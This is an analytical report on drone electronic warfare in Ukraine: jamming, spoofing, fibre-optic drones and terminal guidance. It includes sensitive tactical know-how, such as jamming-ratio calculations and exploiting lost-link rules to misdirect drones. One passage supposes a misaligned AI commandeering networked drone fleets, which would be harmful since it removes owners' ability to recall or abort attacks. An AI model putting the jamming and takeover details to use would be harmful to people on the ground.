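# Electronic warfare and the shift to autonomous and disconnected drones

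## How drones are controlled and how jamming cuts them off

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to block, deceive or locate an opponent's electronic systems. Armies have practised it for nearly as long as they have had radios. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drones have become one of electronic warfare's main targets, because both sides fly them in very large numbers and at first steered almost all of them by radio. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study for the Australian Army, puts Ukraine's average consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month.

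The main type is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which has four propellers. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian attack team, describes the usual single-use model in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. It measures seven to twelve inches along each side, carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, costs about $500 a sortie and flies directly into its target.

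### Three signals

An ordinary attack drone depends on commands from the operator, video sent back from its camera and, if it flies far, satellite navigation. The live radio connection that carries the commands and video is called the link. Commands and video use quite different signals, because stick movements amount to a few numbers while video contains a great deal of data. *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links* (Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner) describes commercial drone signals in which each slice of the remote-control signal is at most 2 megahertz wide and the video takes up about 9 megahertz.

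Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver can no longer use it. The noise must reach the receiver to have any effect. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, a textbook extract, gives the example of a drone's downlink, which can be cut only by getting noise into the ground station. A jammer therefore has to reach the drone to block commands, but to block video it has to reach the operator's end, which may be many kilometres away from the fighting. Reaching that far requires height. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war*, an account of a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, that the Russian systems that search for video signals sit on elevated ground well behind the front. When they succeed, the pilot's goggles fill with static.

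Losing either the control channel or the video channel is enough to spoil an attack. The survey *SoK* (2019) cites a test in which jamming the video channel made first-person flying impossible, because an operator who could not see the drone directly could not manoeuvre it.

Satellite navigation is the most fragile of the signals, and it too is lost at the drone's end. JAPCC's *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components* (2021), from a NATO-affiliated centre, compares the signal's strength at the Earth's surface to a 25-watt light bulb seen from 10,000 miles. In another test in *SoK*, jamming it made drones drift and disabled their return-to-home function. Cheap FPV drones mostly fly without satellite navigation. Jajcay's team had no satellite receivers on its aircraft and navigated by knowing the terrain and following a navigator's spoken directions.

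### The jamming-to-signal ratio

What matters is how strong the jammer is compared with the wanted signal at the receiver. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In open air a radio wave weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled. If the operator and the jammer have equal antennas and use the same band, everything else cancels and the ratio at the drone is

J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

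where both distances run to the drone. The course slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* derive the same expression upside down, as signal over jammer, and keep the antenna gains in.

Suppose a 1-watt operator and a 10-watt jammer stand 10 kilometres apart, and the drone flies from the operator towards the jammer. The two signals are equally strong 2.4 kilometres into the flight, and after that the jammer's is stronger. At the midpoint the distances are equal, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) equals the ratio of the powers, which is 10, or 10 decibels. (Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so 20 decibels is a hundredfold and 30 a thousandfold.) One kilometre from the jammer, the drone is nine times as far from its operator as from the jammer. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so J/S is 10 × 9², or 810, which is about 29 decibels.

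Some links survive a ratio above 1. One exercise in the U.S. Air Force Academy slides describes a radio-guided missile whose receiver works as long as the wanted signal is at least 6% as strong as the jammer's, which means it tolerates a J/S of up to about 17. In the example above, a drone with that receiver could fly 5.6 kilometres towards the jammer before losing its link. With a receiver that tolerated a ratio of 100, it would get 7.6 kilometres, and with one that tolerated 1,000, it would get 9.1. Better radios let a drone get closer to the jammer, but gaining the last kilometre takes very large improvements.

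### Why links fail near the target

An attack drone has to work in the last kilometre before its target. As it flies away from its operator and towards defenders who keep jammers beside the things they want to protect, the operator's signal weakens and the jamming gets stronger. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), a trade-journal article, criticises jamming crews for watching the jammer's strength and neglecting the length of the link they are attacking. In its example, an 8-watt jammer 4 kilometres away overpowers a 5-watt radio 3 kilometres away, but moving the radio half a kilometre closer makes the two level again.

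Low flight makes matters worse, first because buildings and hills come between the drone and an operator who may be 10 kilometres away. Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle to using these drones. Pilots sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia will carry it there after they lose control. Even over smooth ground, the Earth's curvature would hide a drone from a 2-metre-high antenna 30 kilometres away once the drone dropped below about 35 metres.

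The other effect concerns the wave itself. Close to the ground, the reflection off the surface largely cancels the direct wave, and received power falls with roughly the fourth power of distance instead of the square. JED uses this "two-ray" formula for low antennas at ranges beyond about a kilometre. Applied to the same operator and jammer, with antennas of equal height, it gives the right-hand column here:

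| Drone's distance from operator | Distance from jammer | J/S in open air | J/S close to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 km | 7.6 km | 1 (0 dB) | 0.1 (−10 dB) |
| 5 km | 5 km | 10 (10 dB) | 10 (10 dB) |
| 7.6 km | 2.4 km | 100 (20 dB) | 1,000 (30 dB) |
| 9 km | 1 km | 810 (29 dB) | 65,610 (48 dB) |

Flying low helps the operator in the first half of the journey but does serious harm in the second. Under the formula, doubling the height of the jammer's mast also quadruples the power that arrives, which is another reason to put jammers on hills.

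Real links last longer than this arithmetic suggests, mainly because it assumes that the jammer and receiver share a band, and often they do not. Molloy reports that FPV drones worked mostly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 and had spread over roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. A jammer that spreads 10 watts evenly over ten times the receiver's bandwidth puts only 1 watt within that bandwidth. Some drones also carry two or three receivers on separate frequencies, a trainer with a Ukrainian National Guard unit explains in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025). The trainer adds that jammers cannot run day and night because there is not enough power or people. Crews tend to switch them on after noticing a drone, and a skilled pilot may hit the target before the jammer is on.

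Jammers have improved as well. The survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) describes an experimental jammer, built by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, that uses knowledge of the drone's radio protocol. Against one common remote-control system, it had 2.4 times the range of a jammer that swept across the band at the same power, and 5.7 times the range against another. In open air, the sweeping jammer would need about 6 times the power to match it against the first system and about 32 times against the second.

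The command link seems to have resisted jamming better than the video link. Schwennesen found Ukrainian control radios "remarkably resistant" because they hop between frequencies and switch channels automatically. He found video a persistent weak point because the analogue signal is wide, strong and easy to find. However, the engineers who showed him round were describing their own equipment, and a year earlier Jajcay's colleagues had seen few radios of that quality.

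### Jamming, spoofing and takeover

Spoofing is sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, most often a false satellite position. A drone that navigates by satellite then corrects its course using the wrong position. Dułowicz and colleagues distinguish static spoofing, which makes the drone appear stationary to its receiver wherever it really is, from dynamic spoofing, which moves the false position along a path the spoofer chooses.

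Takeover, or commandeering, means making someone else's drone do what the intruder wants. It is a result rather than a technique, and spoofing does not always achieve it. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) gives an example from an officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade, whose unit could make Russian drones crash but could not otherwise control them. The unit imitated the drones' operators and for a time exploited a command to reconnect. A drone that accepted the false command would drop its real controller, fail to find another and fall to the ground.

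The same officer described a trick that needed no false signal. Every drone has a lost-link rule, programmed by its makers or operators, that sets what it does when the link fails. Some drones carry on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. He said his unit would jam a drone of the second kind until it turned back, stop jamming until it came forward again, and repeat this until it ran out of fuel. He was describing his own unit's successes, but the mechanism is plausible. The distinction between jamming a drone and deceiving it is usually fairly clear, but it is less so here, because a jammer who knows the lost-link rule can use it to lead the drone astray.

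Taking full control of a drone by radio requires much more than jamming it. The intruder must send commands in the right format and at the right moment, with the right key if the link is encrypted. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) uses one term, "control command attack", for both blocking a drone's commands and luring it with fake ones, though the second is far harder. Dułowicz and colleagues note that the growing variety of manufacturers and protocols makes a universal takeover method difficult to develop. Noise, by contrast, works on everything in its band. Schwennesen heard that the hopping pattern of the Ukrainian control radios is predictable and so in theory open to spoofing, yet Russian forces appeared much better at jamming signals than at forging them. One engineer told him that they were trying to blind the pilot and had no interest in seizing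 the drone.

### The order to stop and the intruder's order

Drone makers have responded to jamming in three ways. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin glass fibre that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. Other drones use terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the drone to a target the operator has already picked, typically over the final few hundred metres (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, *Mapping the MilTech War*, 2026). Others fly the whole mission with no link to a human.

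All three are remedies for a failed link, but the owner also needs that link to stop a mission. It carries the order to recall a drone, which brings it back, and the order to abort, which stops the attack by turning the drone away, disarming it or destroying it. *UAV Traffic Management* says that when jamming cuts an autonomous drone's link, any input from the ground is compromised, "but the drone will pursue its mission." In the 10-kilometre example, a radio that tolerates a ratio of 100 fails 2.4 kilometres short of a target beside the jammer. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes nearly two and a half minutes to cover that distance. If it can finish the attack alone, its recall window, the time in which an order to stop could still reach it and take effect, closes that long before impact.

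An intruder may also be able to send orders over a drone's control link, and removing the link blocks those orders along with the owner's. Disconnected fleets may therefore be harder for an outsider to commandeer, including a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend), but also harder for their owners to recall or abort. Fibre is an exception because it shuts out radio signals while keeping the owner connected, unless the fibre breaks. Molloy says a growing number of drones connect over the mobile telephone network using ordinary Ukrainian SIM cards. This gives intruders another possible way in, because it places a commercial network between pilot and aircraft, and someone might break into that network's equipment.

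Even the most disconnected drone takes in outside data before launch. Technicians in the workshop that Schwennesen visited install custom firmware, the low-level software that runs the flight controller and radios. Jajcay's team sometimes fixed a dead receiver in the field with a software update. Trench Art (2026) reports that Ukraine's special operations forces fly strike drones that compare the ground below with a stored database when the connection drops, and somebody has to load that database. JAPCC counts the aircraft, the ground station and the systems for logistics and maintenance among the possible entry points into a drone network. An intruder who reaches any of these before take-off does not need a radio link, so cutting the link will not keep that intruder out.

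## Counts from the front: losses to jamming and the spread of fibre-optic drones

There are few public counts of drones lost to jamming, and they do not all measure the same thing. The oldest figure still in circulation comes from *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. *Meatgrinder* put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. That figure is based on interviews and covers every type of drone and every cause of loss, including Russian jamming, whose share is not stated. It is long out of date because Ukraine now flies many more drones. RUSI also found that in 2023 Russia already had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, mostly aimed at drones, a year before fibre-optic drones appeared in numbers.

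In February 2025, the same institute published *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, in which Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the skill of the operator. They had visited five brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and they describe the report as a series of field notes, not an academic study. The estimate includes failures from any cause, so it gives only an upper limit on the share lost to jamming.

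The highest figure comes from a Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut, which claimed that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*, which relays the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The unit has an incentive to overstate its success, and the same account lists distance and terrain among the causes.

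### One team's tally

Jajcay kept the only one of these counts that separates the causes. His team flew in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025, and he counted a hit only if the drone flew all the way to the intended target, identified it correctly, struck it and exploded. The last line of this table is what remains after subtracting his other figures:

| How the sortie ended | Per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
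| Hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31 |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10 |
| The team's own side jammed it without warning | about 3 |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3 |
| Everything else (flat batteries, collisions, misses) | about 10 |

Enemy jamming caused a little over half of the 57 failures. Friendly jamming and interference bring the share to about two thirds, and some of the last ten must be radio failures too, because terrain also cuts links. Watling and Reynolds don't count a dud that reaches its target as a failure. By their definition, the team's failure rate would be about 47%, rather lower than the range they give.

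The 31% could understate or overstate the effect of jamming. It leaves out every request that the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or electronic interference. Jajcay says that including those lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30%, which implies between 43 and 115 refusals for every 100 flights. He does not say how many of the refusals were due to jamming. On the other hand, his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the figure. He gives percentages without the number of sorties behind them, and they describe one team in one of the sectors of the front with the heaviest fighting. Still, he had no product to sell or success to advertise, and he argues against buying these drones at all.

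Schwennesen, by contrast, found that Ukrainian control radios hold up well under jamming. He gives no loss rate, and his hosts were an elite unit with its own engineers, while Jajcay's team flew with unencrypted analogue radios. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can lose a third of its $500 drones to jamming and keep flying them if it can buy enough. Schwennesen expects analogue radio drones to continue to dominate the front line for that reason, with fibre-optic drones used where jamming is worst.

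### How a fibre-optic drone works

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thick as a human hair. The fibre unwinds from the drone as it flies and settles on the ground or in the trees behind it, so the drone does not have to drag the whole length. Pulses of light in the fibre carry the operator's commands to the drone and video back.

*Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, points out that armies have guided munitions by wire for decades. Fibre gives the operator of a cheap drone a picture that stays clear down to the ground, behind hills and under trees, where a radio drone's video breaks up. It also leaves no radio signal for a direction finder to detect. Since the drone does not have to power a transmitter, it can land beside a road and wait, for several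 hours according to Jajcay. ISW describes a Russian module that lets a drone hibernate for several weeks before its operator wakes it.

Carrying fibre leaves a small drone with less room and weight for explosives. ISW cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", who says that the longer-ranged fibre drones carry only 1.5 to 3 kilograms of explosive, enough to immobilise a car and injure the people in it. The Ukrainians whom Schwennesen met were trying to recover some of the lost room by experimenting with fitting electronics into the hollow core of the spool.

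In mid-2025 a fibre drone with 10 kilometres of cable also cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range, according to Jajcay. He never flew one himself, but several operators told him they actively resisted using them. The fibre limits how sharply the drone can manoeuvre, and circling a target or doubling back risks tangling the line. In undergrowth the fibre catches on branches and "snaps like straw at the wrong angle", as The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2025) puts it, and a single passing car or animal can break it. A Ukrainian source told reporters for Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) that frost makes the line glint in winter.

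The owner of a fibre-optic drone keeps more control than the owner of a radio-controlled one, as long as the fibre holds. In the earlier example of a drone flying towards a jammer, even a good radio link failed 2.4 kilometres short of the target. A fibre operator can see the target and turn the drone away until just before impact, so the recall window stays open for the whole flight. Bringing the drone home is harder than aborting the attack, because it cannot safely double back. If the fibre breaks, the operator can do neither. Published accounts describe this only as a loss of control, which for a fast and unstable aircraft usually means a crash. A drone waiting beside a road for hours has a very long recall window, but cars or animals may cut the line during that time.

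To take over such a drone, an outsider has to reach the fibre or the equipment at the operator's end. That equipment is becoming more uniform. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that operators have had to carry three to five control systems because every manufacturer supplies its own, and his ministry has introduced a universal ground station to replace them. Operators will have less to carry, but a single flaw in the station's software could affect many more drones than a flaw in any one of the old systems.

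### Stopping a drone that cannot be jammed

Defenders have resorted to attacking the aircraft, the fibre or the crew. In the Atlantic Council article *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, Sutea (2026) lists physical barriers, radar tripwires, acoustic sensors and experimental AI detection systems, with shotguns as the last resort. Ukrainian authorities have been putting up nets along the highway between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk.

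The fibre is a weak point that is hard to exploit. In September 2025 military bloggers on both sides described a 150-metre barbed-wire fence, spun by a motor to catch and snap any fibre lying across it. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) presents this as a theory and gives no count of drones stopped. Ukrainian troops had some success following fibres back to the Russians flying the drones, because the strands shine in bright sunlight. Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones* explains that this method has faded because so many old fibres now cover the busiest battlefields that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to pick out the one that leads to a live crew.

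In June 2026 a Russian air defence platoon commander with the call sign Varyag described Ukrainian heavy bomber drones that had switched to fibre to escape jamming, yet he put the chance of jamming them at 50-50. *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, takes the story from the defence ministry by way of a state news agency. His estimate is hard to explain, because jamming cannot affect a link that runs entirely through optical fibre. Perhaps these drones keep some radio equipment on board, or perhaps he was talking about heavy drones in general. He also said that his men use guns and FPV drones against them, which is easier to believe.

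None of these methods gives the defender control of the drone. They destroy it or cut it off.

### Kursk

Most accounts date the first fibre-optic drones of the war to 2024, although 404 Media puts them in 2023. They first appeared at scale in August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The Ukrainians there depended on one supply road, from Sumy to Sudzha, and Russian crews attacked it with fibre-optic drones for seven months. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

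Sutea examined strike videos that Russian war bloggers published between August 2024 and September 2025. A disproportionate share of the fibre-drone attacks in them took place in the Kursk sector, a small fraction of the front. He also reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia did in Kursk, a ratio he calls unprecedented and attributes partly to fibre drones.

The videos are a rather weak basis for measurement because bloggers publish hits and leave out misses. They also had most reason to celebrate the campaign to drive Ukrainian troops off Russian soil, and if they posted Kursk strikes more eagerly than others, the sector would look busier than it was. The article gives no number of videos and no percentages. Mines, artillery and ordinary drones also destroyed some of the vehicles, and a force at the end of a single road would have been losing trucks anyway.

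Ukrainian evidence strengthens the case. A Ukrainian medic quoted by Sutea said that fibre drones were watching every route and "our logistics just collapsed". ISW cites Ukrainian sources who called the drones instrumental in breaking the supply lines into Kursk. Tatarigami, the founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight, takes a similar view of the campaign. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, an account of the group's findings, credits the fibre drones of Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, with damaging or destroying hundreds of vehicles within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Because Russian footage and Ukrainian testimony agree, it seems safe to say that the drones did serious damage to that supply route, even though a beaten army may prefer to blame a weapon that nobody could have jammed. This evidence does not establish whether Ukraine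 would have held Kursk without them.

### The spread along the front

After Kursk, fibre-optic drones spread to the rest of the front and reached further behind it. According to ISW, Russian fibre-optic drones could strike about 7 kilometres deep in early spring 2025 and about 20 kilometres deep by the summer. Ukrainian developers have since built longer-range drones. Sutea counts more than 80 Ukrainian fibre-optic systems approved for use and describes one with a range of about 40 kilometres.

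The best Ukrainian numbers come from the defence ministry. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026) reports that the army received 374,000 fibre drones under central contracts in 2025, and that deliveries in 2026 had already passed 92% of that total by April. Average monthly deliveries therefore rose from about 31,000 in 2025 to at least 86,000 in early 2026, nearly three times as many. If Ukraine used a little over 200,000 drones of all kinds a month in 2025, as Molloy reports, these contracts covered at most about 15% of them. The ministry was announcing the success of its own purchasing reform, and it counted drones delivered rather than drones flown. Units also obtain drones outside the central contracts, so the true share of fibre drones could be higher.

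*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, has since reported in *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) that the Guard's frequency of hits doubled in 2026 and its frequency of destroyed targets more than quadrupled. Fibre drones may not explain the improvement, because more drones, better crews or terminal guidance would also produce more hits. The figures also come from the Guard itself.

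On the Russian side, Tatarigami found that 60% of FPV drones were fibre-optic in "certain key sectors", at a time when Russia was launching about 10,000 FPV drones a day. Euromaidan Press writes that most of Russia's small FPV drones now use fibre, but trade figures give some reason to doubt this broader claim. Chinese shipments of optical fibre to Russia rose from about 192,000 kilometres in May 2025 to 528,000 in August, according to Washington Post figures cited by Euromaidan Press. 404 Media gives a peak of 717,500 kilometres in November. At 10 kilometres per drone, the November shipment would equip about 72,000 drones, roughly a quarter of the 300,000 that Russia launches in a month at Tatarigami's rate. At 20 kilometres per drone, it would equip about an eighth.

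So 60% in the most important sectors is quite possible, but a majority along the whole front would need far more fibre than China was recorded as sending in 2025. Imports may have kept growing in 2026, and customs records may miss a lot. 404 Media also repeats a Kyiv Post estimate that the two armies together use 50 to 60 million kilometres of fibre a year. That is more than three times the combined total of a full year of Russian imports at the November peak and all of Ukraine's 2025 deliveries, even assuming 20 kilometres on every drone. Either one set of numbers must be badly wrong, or the two must refer to different things.

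Fibre-optic guidance is also spreading to other aircraft. Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, reported on 19 November 2026 that Russia had stepped up its use of fibre-guided Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing attack drones that fly at about 50 metres and reach up to 30 kilometres. A year earlier he had seen only first attempts, he says in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). An ISW update describes Russian fibre drones that act as radio relays for other drones and extend their range to 60 kilometres. The last leg therefore relies on a radio link, which can be jammed.

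Outside Ukraine, 404 Media reports, Iran used fibre-guided drones in March 2026 to strike American targets, including a helicopter parked in Iraq.

### Looking for the effect from space

In *On 'FIRMS' Ground*, Durfee, a graduate student in strategic studies, tried to measure the effect of fibre-optic drones without relying on either army. He used NASA's public satellite map of active fires, which The Economist filters with machine learning to pick out fires caused by the war. He measured how far each of these fires was from the front line, as drawn by the mapping site LiveUAMap. He then compared May to September 2024 with the same months of 2025, leaving out the rest of the year because cloud spoils the satellite data.

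The fires moved farther from the front between 2024 and 2025. The median distance rose from 12.3 kilometres to 19, and the most common distance from about 1.6 kilometres to 2.6. Fires at least 10 kilometres out and those at least 20 kilometres out each became about 12% more common relative to the rest. Durfee concludes that this supports the reports of longer-ranged drone strikes but cannot show causation without data on how often each side used each weapon.

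The distances themselves also support that caution. By Durfee's own account, an operator was lucky to get a radio drone 10 kilometres behind the front. Yet more than half of the fires in 2024 were over 12 kilometres from it, so something other than FPV drones must have started most of those. In 2025 half of the fires were beyond 19 kilometres, which is about as far as Russian fibre drones could reach even by the summer. The median therefore mostly reflects missiles, bombs, artillery and larger drones. It would also rise if both armies fired fewer shells at the front line, and the satellites did record fewer fires overall in 2025. The range of radio drones also increased in the same period. ISW reports that relay aircraft let the radio-controlled Molniya fly up to 50 kilometres, when FPV drones had typically managed 5 to 15.

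The most common distance rose from 1.6 to 2.6 kilometres. Both figures are well within FPV range, and this may be the more relevant result, but radio drones could reach that far too.

### The price of fibre

Ukraine produces no optical fibre, and in the spring of 2025 its drones destroyed Russia's only fibre factory, in Saransk. Both countries now depend on China for the fibre for their drones. China holds over 60% of the world's production capacity, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅* (2026) by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency.

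Investigators posing as buyers wrote to Chinese manufacturers and obtained evidence that the companies were willing to supply Russia's arms industry, despite Chinese export restrictions dating from 2023. Nordsint published the work as *Gone fishing* (2026), and The Insider published it separately as *How much are drone coils these days?*. The Insider found that suppliers had raised their prices as much as threefold after the Ukrainian strikes on Russian production.

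Fibre has become more expensive partly because of the war and partly because data centres need enormous amounts of it, and technology companies have been signing very large contracts to get it. 404 Media puts the price of a kilometre of Chinese fibre at $2.33 in 2025 and $5.83 in 2026. The price of a finished drone spool has risen much more steeply. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian soldier, wrote in May 2026 that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost $300 and was now "easily $2500". Plain fibre of that length would cost about $290 at the 2026 price, so most of the increase must come from winding, scarcity or middlemen. Ukraine's defence ministry says prices have risen and fluctuated by a factor of two to six. Manufacturers had signed fixed-price contracts that they could no longer afford to fulfil, and since the end of March 2026 the ministry has let the contract price follow the cost of the fibre.

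Zhluktenko also said troops were using fibre less than before. The ministry's deliveries and the National Guard's 70% figure suggest the opposite. Both accounts could be right if the state is paying the higher price while units that buy their own spools cut back, or if only the longest spools have become rare.

### Was jamming the cause?

Frontelligence Insight says Ukrainian jamming worked so well that it forced Russia to change its drones. This fits the order of events, since radio drones came first, heavy jamming followed, and fibre-optic drones arrived at scale in August 2024. But RUSI's 2023 count of Russian jamming systems shows that Ukrainian pilots were facing dense jamming at least a year earlier. If jamming alone drove the change to fibre, Ukraine might have been expected to switch first.

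Supply explains the difference better. In August 2025, China sent Russia 528,000 kilometres of fibre and Ukraine about 116 kilometres. Ukraine got more by other routes, and The Moscow Times found spools on sale on AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, but Ukrainian drone makers were clearly short of fibre. Jajcay described fibre drones as chronically scarce in mid-2025. Supply therefore explains much of who switched first and how fast, but not why anyone wanted to switch, since plentiful fibre alone would not lead makers to add it to drones that flew well without it.

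Russian units that chose fibre-optic drones in early 2025 must have badly wanted a link that did not fail. The drones cost twice as much as ordinary radio drones and were harder to fly. They reached about 7 kilometres, no farther than radio drones, so range does not explain their early adoption either.

Jajcay's tally makes it possible to estimate when such a link is worth the money. Suppose that a fibre drone loses nothing to jamming or interference and otherwise does as well as a radio drone. If radio trouble stops a share *j* of radio sorties, and the fibre drone costs *r* times as much, then fibre gives cheaper hits only when

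*j* > 1 − 1/*r*

If a fibre-optic drone costs twice as much as a radio drone, it lowers the cost per hit only when radio trouble stops more than half of all radio sorties. In Jajcay's team it stopped about 37%. Avoiding that trouble with fibre would have raised the share of drones that hit from 43% to about 68%, but also raised the cost per hit from around $1,160 to $1,470. When enemy jammers were on, however, he found that flying became "effectively impossible". Radio trouble then stops nearly every sortie, and fibre is by far the cheaper option per hit. If the cable accounts for all of the extra cost, a two- to sixfold increase in its price raises the 50% threshold to between 67 and 86%.

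The estimate is crude. It ignores snagged fibres, which would weaken the case for fibre drones, and the many sorties that Jajcay's team had to refuse, some of which a fibre drone could have flown. Commanders also care about more than the cost of a hit, especially when the target is a tank. Still, the estimate predicts that fibre drones should take over where jamming is heavy and radio drones should remain in use elsewhere, which roughly matches the reports. Tatarigami's 60% applies to key sectors. Near Kharkiv, according to a Ukrainian brigade that ISW cites, the Russians still mostly flew radio drones.

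The brigade gave a different reason, a lack of trained fibre operators. Russia also sends its best units and scarcest equipment to the key sectors, whether or not the jamming there is worse. A proper test would compare each sector's share of fibre-optic drones with its density of jammers, but the public figures are too coarse for that. Kursk has the same problem, since Sutea attributes the choice of Kursk to its single road, which made it an ideal proving ground, and not to unusually heavy jamming.

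Apart from jamming, terrain is the best-evidenced cause of the spread of fibre-optic drones. In March 2025 Beskrestnov warned that Russian fibre drones were hitting trucks on roads through the Serebrianka forest in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian drivers had thought they were safe there because trees interfere with radio signals, and FPV drones had hardly been able to operate under them. Fibre solved that problem, which would have existed even without jamming. It also solves the problem of drones losing their radio signal behind a building in the last few metres of flight.

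Video quality is harder to separate from jamming as a reason for switching to fibre. Pilots value the clearer picture that fibre gives, but Russian jammers mainly target the video signal, so a pilot who switches for a better picture may well be escaping a jammer.

An army's own jamming also pushes it towards fibre drones, because it can ground the army's radio drones. Friendly jamming kept Jajcay's team from taking off for hours at a time. Fibre drones can fly while their own side jams. ISW reports that Russian crews flew them against Ukrainian armour while Russian jammers kept Ukrainian drones out of the air, and that they also used fibre drones to knock out Ukrainian jammers before sending in radio drones.

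The evidence supports the claim that jamming was the main reason for wanting fibre, with terrain second. Access to Chinese factories was the biggest factor in who got it and when. Jamming has also led to countermeasures that still use radio. Russia has turned to mesh networks for attack drones that fly much too far for any spool of fibre. Each drone relays signals to the others, so a jammer has to silence all of them. Starlink's cut-off of Russian terminals in February 2026 sped up this change.

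If fibre stays expensive, armies will look for other ways around jamming. Roy Gardiner, an analyst with the group Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that a Starlink antenna, which is destroyed with the drone, now costs less than the longest fibre spools. He expects that as fibre drones become harder to get, armies will move faster towards drones that fly at least partly on their own.

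## Trials and combat results of terminal guidance

Terminal guidance needs little more than a camera and a small computer board on an ordinary FPV drone. The pilot still uses a radio link to take off, fly to the target area and find the target. The software takes over only for the final approach.

### How the drone holds its target

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes how crews operate VGI-9, a widely used system. Before each mission the crew enters a PIN to enable the targeting function, so that anyone who captures the drone cannot use it. The pilot flies by video and sees a reading of the jamming's strength. If the link starts to fail on the way, the pilot can switch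 on a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. Once the target is in sight, the pilot locks on to it and the drone dives without further input.

TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100 and works in much the same way. When the company demonstrated it to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch as a moving truck came into view, and a red square closed around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test flight in a field outside Kyiv, where an employee drove an old car along a dirt road as the target. After seeing a red flash, the pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew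 itself to the car.

The sequence also appears in combat footage that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone lost its signal several times early in the flight. A menu for confirming the target then appeared, and six seconds later the on-screen message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". Until then the drone depended on its radio link as much as any other, and the Russians could evidently watch its video.

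Lock-on range therefore matters a great deal. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. TFL-1 takes over for the last 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone enters that area. Against a stronger jammer, 500 metres may be too short. In the earlier example of a 10-watt jammer 10 kilometres from the operator, even a radio that tolerated a jamming-to-signal ratio of 1,000 failed about 900 metres from the target. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Kolibri, a newer drone with TFL-1, can lock on from up to 1,000 metres, which would be just enough in that example.

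### What breaks the lock

A camera tracker typically searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the object it has been following. Smoke hides the detail it needs for a match. If a truck drives behind a building, the software must predict where it will reappear or stop tracking it. In a column of similar trucks, the tracker can switch from one to another without registering an error, and the drone then hits a truck that nobody selected.

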